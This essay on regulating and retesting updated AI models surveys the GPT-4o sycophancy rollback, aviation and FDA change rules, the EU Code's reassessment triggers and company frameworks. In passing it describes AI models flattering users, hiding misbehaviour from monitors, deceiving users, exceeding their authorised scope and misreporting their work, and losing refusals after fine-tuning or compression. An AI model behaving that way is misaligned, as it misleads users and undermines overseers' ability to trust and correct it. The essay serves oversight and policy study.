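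A developer can't assume, then, that last year's monitor works equally well on this year's model. It can measure the change by instructing both versions to misbehave in known ways and counting how many cases the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80% of these cases in the old version and only 50% in the new one, 40 flags for uninstructed misbehaviour in each would correspond to about 50 real cases in the old version and 80 in the new. This correction assumes that instructed misbehaviour is as easy to detect as misbehaviour that arises by itself. A model might hide uninstructed misbehaviour better, or make no effort to hide it.

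### An update that passed its tests

Comparing two versions can reveal only the changes that testers measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, reinforced their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

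The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. It also appeared popular in a trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model didn't include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

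A larger trial would probably not have helped. People often like flattery, so a measure of user preference could improve as the model became more sycophantic. The most useful warning came from the expert testers, but OpenAI gave their unscored impressions too little weight against the scored results. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

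Developers can also look for changes without deciding in advance what to measure. They can send thousands of ordinary conversations to both versions and read the pairs of answers that differ most. If the difference is too subtle or too rare to notice, they can amplify it first. A developer who doesn't suspect flattery might still notice it when the amplified version of an update praises every idea it receives. Reichherzer and colleagues took their amplification step from a 2025 technique that Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed to discover rare, undesired behaviour in a changed model.

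## When do rules require a changed model to be tested again?

OpenAI decided for itself which tests the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had to pass before release. By contrast, when manufacturers of aircraft or medical devices change an approved product, a regulator helps decide how much of the old evidence they can keep and what they have to test again. The newer rules for AI models have to address the same question, although less is known about what a change to a model does.

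### Changed aircraft and changed medical software

Type approval covers one design, so an altered design may need a new approval. American and European aviation authorities use nearly the same rule, called the changed product rule, to decide when it does. The manufacturer proposes how to classify the change, and the authority accepts or rejects that classification.

| Size of the change | Example | What the manufacturer must do |
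|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Replacing four engines with two | Apply for a new type certificate, as for a new aircraft |
| Significant | Adding a pressurised cabin | Amend the certificate, and show that the changed and affected parts meet today's safety rules |
| Not significant | Fitting a newer radio | Show that the change meets the rules behind the original approval |

A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates an assumption behind the original approval. Parts that the change doesn't affect keep their old approval. The authority can accept older rules where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety.

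The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. American regulators approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In Boeing's first safety assessment, MCAS could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the assessment it had given the regulator still described the weaker version. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that regulators examine every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, instead of looking at the changed parts separately.

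Manufacturers save a great deal of work by retesting only the parts affected by a change, but they need to know which parts those are. Nobody can reliably identify them in a neural network. For example, fine-tuning a model on coding examples can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even though the training data contains nothing about refusals. A language model's approval also rests on assumptions, such as who will use it and with which tools, and these are easier to check after a change than the weights.

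Developers of medical software that uses machine learning want to retrain it often, but a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each version could take months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The developer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

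Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could immediately release a retrained version that meets both conditions, but not one that finds only 90%, even if the shortfall might be due to chance. Teaching the software to look for tumours would change its intended use, so the company would have to apply again.

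The FDA agrees to the test and the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so a developer can't set the pass mark to fit its new version's score. This suits a device with one narrow task. A company could write a similar test plan for whether a bank's assistant refuses to disclose account details, but not for everything a general chatbot might do.

### Full assessments and lighter tests in the EU Code

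The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, contains detailed retesting rules for the most capable models. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as chemical and biological attacks, major cyberattacks, mass manipulation and the loss of human control over a model.

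Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It then explains the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points (Measure 1.2). It chooses these points and has to justify them. They can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model may use for each task, or what tools it has. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, which include using suitably qualified staff and, for most risks, allowing about 20 business days. If the results are worrying, the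 developer extends the tests or begins a full assessment.

The developer also has to repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's conclusion (Measure 7.6). Examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute
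- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real use.

A developer may have to reassess a model that nobody has altered. For example, AISI found that one model's time horizon grew from about 2 hours to 14 with a larger token limit. That could be grounds for reassessing the model if the original tests had stopped at the lower limit.

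A developer that changes a model on purpose has to finish the assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed version. In other cases, it has a reasonable amount of time to finish them. The AI Office can let a developer deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version straight away.

Whether a developer must fully reassess an updated model depends largely on the word "materially". If the developer judges that an update is immaterial, it does not have to do a full assessment, and it usually bases that judgement on light tests that it chose. The Code also lets developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A company that adds web search to a model could keep its old results on the chemistry the model can recall without search, but it would have to test what the model can now find.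 A developer could also keep old results on refusals after a round of post-training if it believed that the training had not affected them.

Developers must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an accepted one.

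One less noticed requirement resembles the FDA's plans. The Model Report must outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. This gives the AI Office some warning, but the AI Office doesn't agree tests or pass marks with the developer for those versions, or approve them in advance.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

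Appendix 2 of the Code allows a developer to rely on the assessment of another model. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, the developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have the report. A model released before the Code was published can also be a reference model, even without that assessment. This exception is limited, because a new model would have to be no more dangerous than one from before July 2025. In either case, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The Code presumes that developers know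 the models they made well enough.

The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
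3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or protections that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin or a minimum number of tests, so a developer could calculate both with a non-inferiority test or could run 50 prompts and call the difference negligible.

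A reference model can lose its status, for example when an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or to complete the parts of the newer model's assessment that it skipped. The developer doesn't have to withdraw the newer model under this rule in the meantime, although the same incident may require an earlier update of that model's own report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, six months is long enough that a developer could finish the missing tests after most of its customers have stopped using the model.

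### Applying the conditions to a model family

The table uses the released version in the earlier family tree as the reference model and applies the three conditions to that version's compressed copy, a customer's fine-tune and the larger model made by the same recipe.

| Variant | No new way to cause harm | No higher benchmark scores | No known difference that raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
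| Compressed copy | Usually met | Usually met | Met, unless someone tests the refusals and finds a loss |
| Customer's fine-tune | Depends on the new use | Usually met | Doubtful |
| Larger model | Often not met | Not met | Not met |

The compressed copy passes most easily, but sometimes it shouldn't. Compression can remove refusals while answer quality stays about the same, as it did in Kadadekar's experiments. A light benchmark of dangerous knowledge would probably show little change in such a copy. The condition about scores makes sense only for capability benchmarks, where a higher score means more danger. If it were applied literally to refusal rates, a model would pass even if its refusal rate had fallen sharply.

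Only the condition about differences known to the developer could cover this problem, and a developer that never tests the copy's refusals knows of none. A regulator could reply that the developer should reasonably expect these losses because researchers have published evidence of them. That argument is fairly strong for the formats that did badly in Kadadekar's tests but weak for those that barely changed.

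The bank's fine-tuned assistant also has about the same capabilities as the original, so benchmark scores wouldn't disqualify it. But its protections are in doubt, because researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. The bank has a more basic problem if it uses the model through an interface. Unlike the software company, which can show that it knows the original well, the bank can't see the weights, the architecture or the full test results, so it could hardly treat the original as its own reference model. A leak of one customer's balance also isn't a systemic risk in the Code's sense, so privacy law and banking rules would matter more to the bank than Appendix 2.

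The conditions work well for the larger model. It will normally score higher on tests of dangerous capability, so its developer has to carry out the full assessment even if the model refuses harmful requests as often as the smaller one.

An early post-training snapshot rarely qualifies as the reference model, because the developer would first have to put it through the full assessment and report the result to the AI Office. Testing an early snapshot therefore doesn't usually reduce what the developer must do before releasing the finished model.

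### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Further post-training by the provider therefore doesn't legally create a new model, and falls under the rules for updating a Model Report.

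Under the Commission's test, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out how much computation that was, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, where 10²⁵ is the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk.

Few customers will come near this threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each of the bank's 2,000 transcripts contains 1,000 tokens. Training the same network takes roughly the same computation per token, so the bank would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. It trains on 2 million, so it would need 2.5 million times as much data. Compressing, pruning or merging a model takes hardly any training.

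A compute threshold is easy to measure and spares thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but it is a poor guide to changes in safety. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The threshold is a better guide to new capability, which usually takes more training. However, a model's existing capability becomes more dangerous once its refusals are gone.

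The Code addresses part of this gap by placing the duty on the original developer. When the developer's case for safety relies on protections, its full assessment must test them under pressure, for example from fine-tuning attacks. The assessment must also consider how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. This can show that a model is fragile in general, but not how training on the bank's own transcripts affected it.

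The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until the Commission or a court rules on a disputed update, companies can only guess how large a change must be to count as material.

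### Company policies, from compute to judgement

The first company policies set numerical triggers for retesting, based on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, using it in a run of the same size doubles the effective compute.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* relied on continual evaluations of models before and after the company added protections. OpenAI planned to run these evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled.

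These triggers suited a period when most gains came from larger pretraining runs. They became harder to apply as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made models much more capable without a larger base model. A developer could try to convert such a gain into effective compute, but it would have to test the model first to measure the gain.

Current policies depend more on judgement. Under the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those covered in its latest report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have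 meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* with a second version. It covers new and updated releases that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which the company has no suitable protections. These can include existing models that OpenAI opens to fine-tuning or gives significant new features. A model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version.

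All three companies decide whether to retest a model mainly by whether it has become more capable. A version that is equally capable but less cautious may not meet their written criteria for retesting, even though many of the changes researchers have measured after fine-tuning and compression are of this kind.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a critical comparison of AI companies, called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but recommended replacing its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Outsiders could check a numerical threshold more easily than the word "significantly", but effective compute was also numerical and missed much of what mattered. A better threshold would be based on the safety property itself, such as the largest acceptable fall in a refusal rate.

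Companies can be stricter in practice than their written triggers require. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the model, which was due for release in October 2026, after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. These are failures of propensity, and OpenAI found them through tests that a rule based only on capability wouldn't have required.

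### How OpenAI restates the European rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use companies' own safety policies to hold them to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) serves as the safety framework required by California's frontier AI law and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

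OpenAI's summary follows the Code closely, but some of its wording is narrower.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests at trigger points | The developer "will" run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Changes that can require an updated report | Capabilities, propensities or affordances, through post-training, tools or inference compute | Capabilities, through post-training; also new uses or integrations that materially increase risk |
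| Skipping the six-monthly update | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Deliberate changes | Finish the assessment and report before release | Update the report "as appropriate" after an assessment |

Suppose a round of post-training doesn't change a model's capabilities but makes it more willing to exceed its instructions. After six months, the Code's first exemption wouldn't apply because a propensity has changed, but under OpenAI's wording it would. OpenAI may only have been summarizing the Code, since it gives its grounds for updating a report as examples, and as a signatory it can't reduce its commitments by paraphrasing them. Still, staff who decide whether a changed model needs a new report are more likely to follow their own company's document than the Code.

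OpenAI also treats the result of one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model. If it applies this consistently, better prompting or a larger token budget would give it a reason to look at an old model again.

### Reviews when a model gains access

In November 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of trigger, based on where a model will be used. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. Each review covers the model together with the protections around it.

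During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it relies mostly on isolation. The model trains without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the system by trying to break out of it. When employees start using a model for real work, it needs more access, so its own behaviour and the remaining controls matter more. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

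A review at each stage can catch dangers that comparing weights would miss, because a model can gain opportunities to do harm without its weights changing. This happened when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reviewed that version beforehand and still missed the worst behaviour, so the quality of a review depends on its tests and the time spent on it.

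Stage reviews are less useful once a model is in public use. A new system prompt, a patch to its refusals or a larger token limit doesn't move the model to another stage, so the company needs a separate rule for those changes.

### The confidential American framework

In the United States, federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), that directed several departments to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities within 60 days, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that this part of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

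The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before officials briefed the companies, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

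Little else is public, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential. The order asks companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release, but neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive.

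Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company should resubmit a model that it has changed. The question arises even before release, because a developer could hand over a model 30 days early and keep training it. The government's result would then apply only to the version it tested. And because the tests concern cyber capability, they might not detect an update that weakens the model's refusals without changing its skills.

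On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a two-page accord with the president that creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. Monitoring during deployment should in principle cover updated models, but the auditor assesses the company's controls, which doesn't require testing every new version.

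### Light tests and slow tests

Light tests are useful as triggers for retesting only if they detect the changes that matter. Seth and colleagues' lending assistant became more biased after fine-tuning while its general refusal rate barely fell, so a light test of refusals would have passed it. OpenAI's standard tests likewise missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

One option is to give every changed model the full assessment. If each assessment took the Code's figure of 20 business days, or four weeks, a developer that releases an update every two weeks would have two versions in testing at any time, and its users would always have a version at least four weeks old. A company with enough staff and computers could do this. The delay is more harmful when an update fixes a problem, because users keep the faulty version while the fix is tested.

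Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a fault harms the user in 1 of every 10,000, or 1,000 conversations a day. If the developer must wait four weeks for a full assessment before releasing a repair, the fault will harm users in another 28,000 conversations. If the developer instead releases the repair after a day of light tests, the repair might introduce a new fault that is ten times as common and takes two weeks to discover. That fault would harm users in 140,000 conversations. Ignoring the harm during that day of tests, the quick release does less expected harm as long as the chance of such a fault is below 20%.

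Companies can make some repairs without facing this choice. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI returned to the earlier version, which it had already tested and used. Anthropic corrected most of Fable 5's poor answers about self-harm by changing the system prompt. A new prompt can also have side effects, but the company can reverse it in minutes.

Light tests can also be much better than the ones the rules now permit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan to keep up with frequent updates through automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests can be large, and they can measure refusals as well as capability. At prices close to those in Broadwater's experiments, a developer could send every update tens of thousands of requests that it should refuse and compare the results with the previous version's within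 a day. The developer could then reserve the four-week assessment for updates that change what the model can do or has access to, or that fail the quick comparison.

The calculation above would favour quick repairs much less if the possible harm were a biological attack. It counts every harmful conversation as equally bad and assumes that the developer has two weeks to notice a new fault and withdraw the update. Someone who had already obtained working instructions for a pathogen would still have them after the developer withdrew the update.
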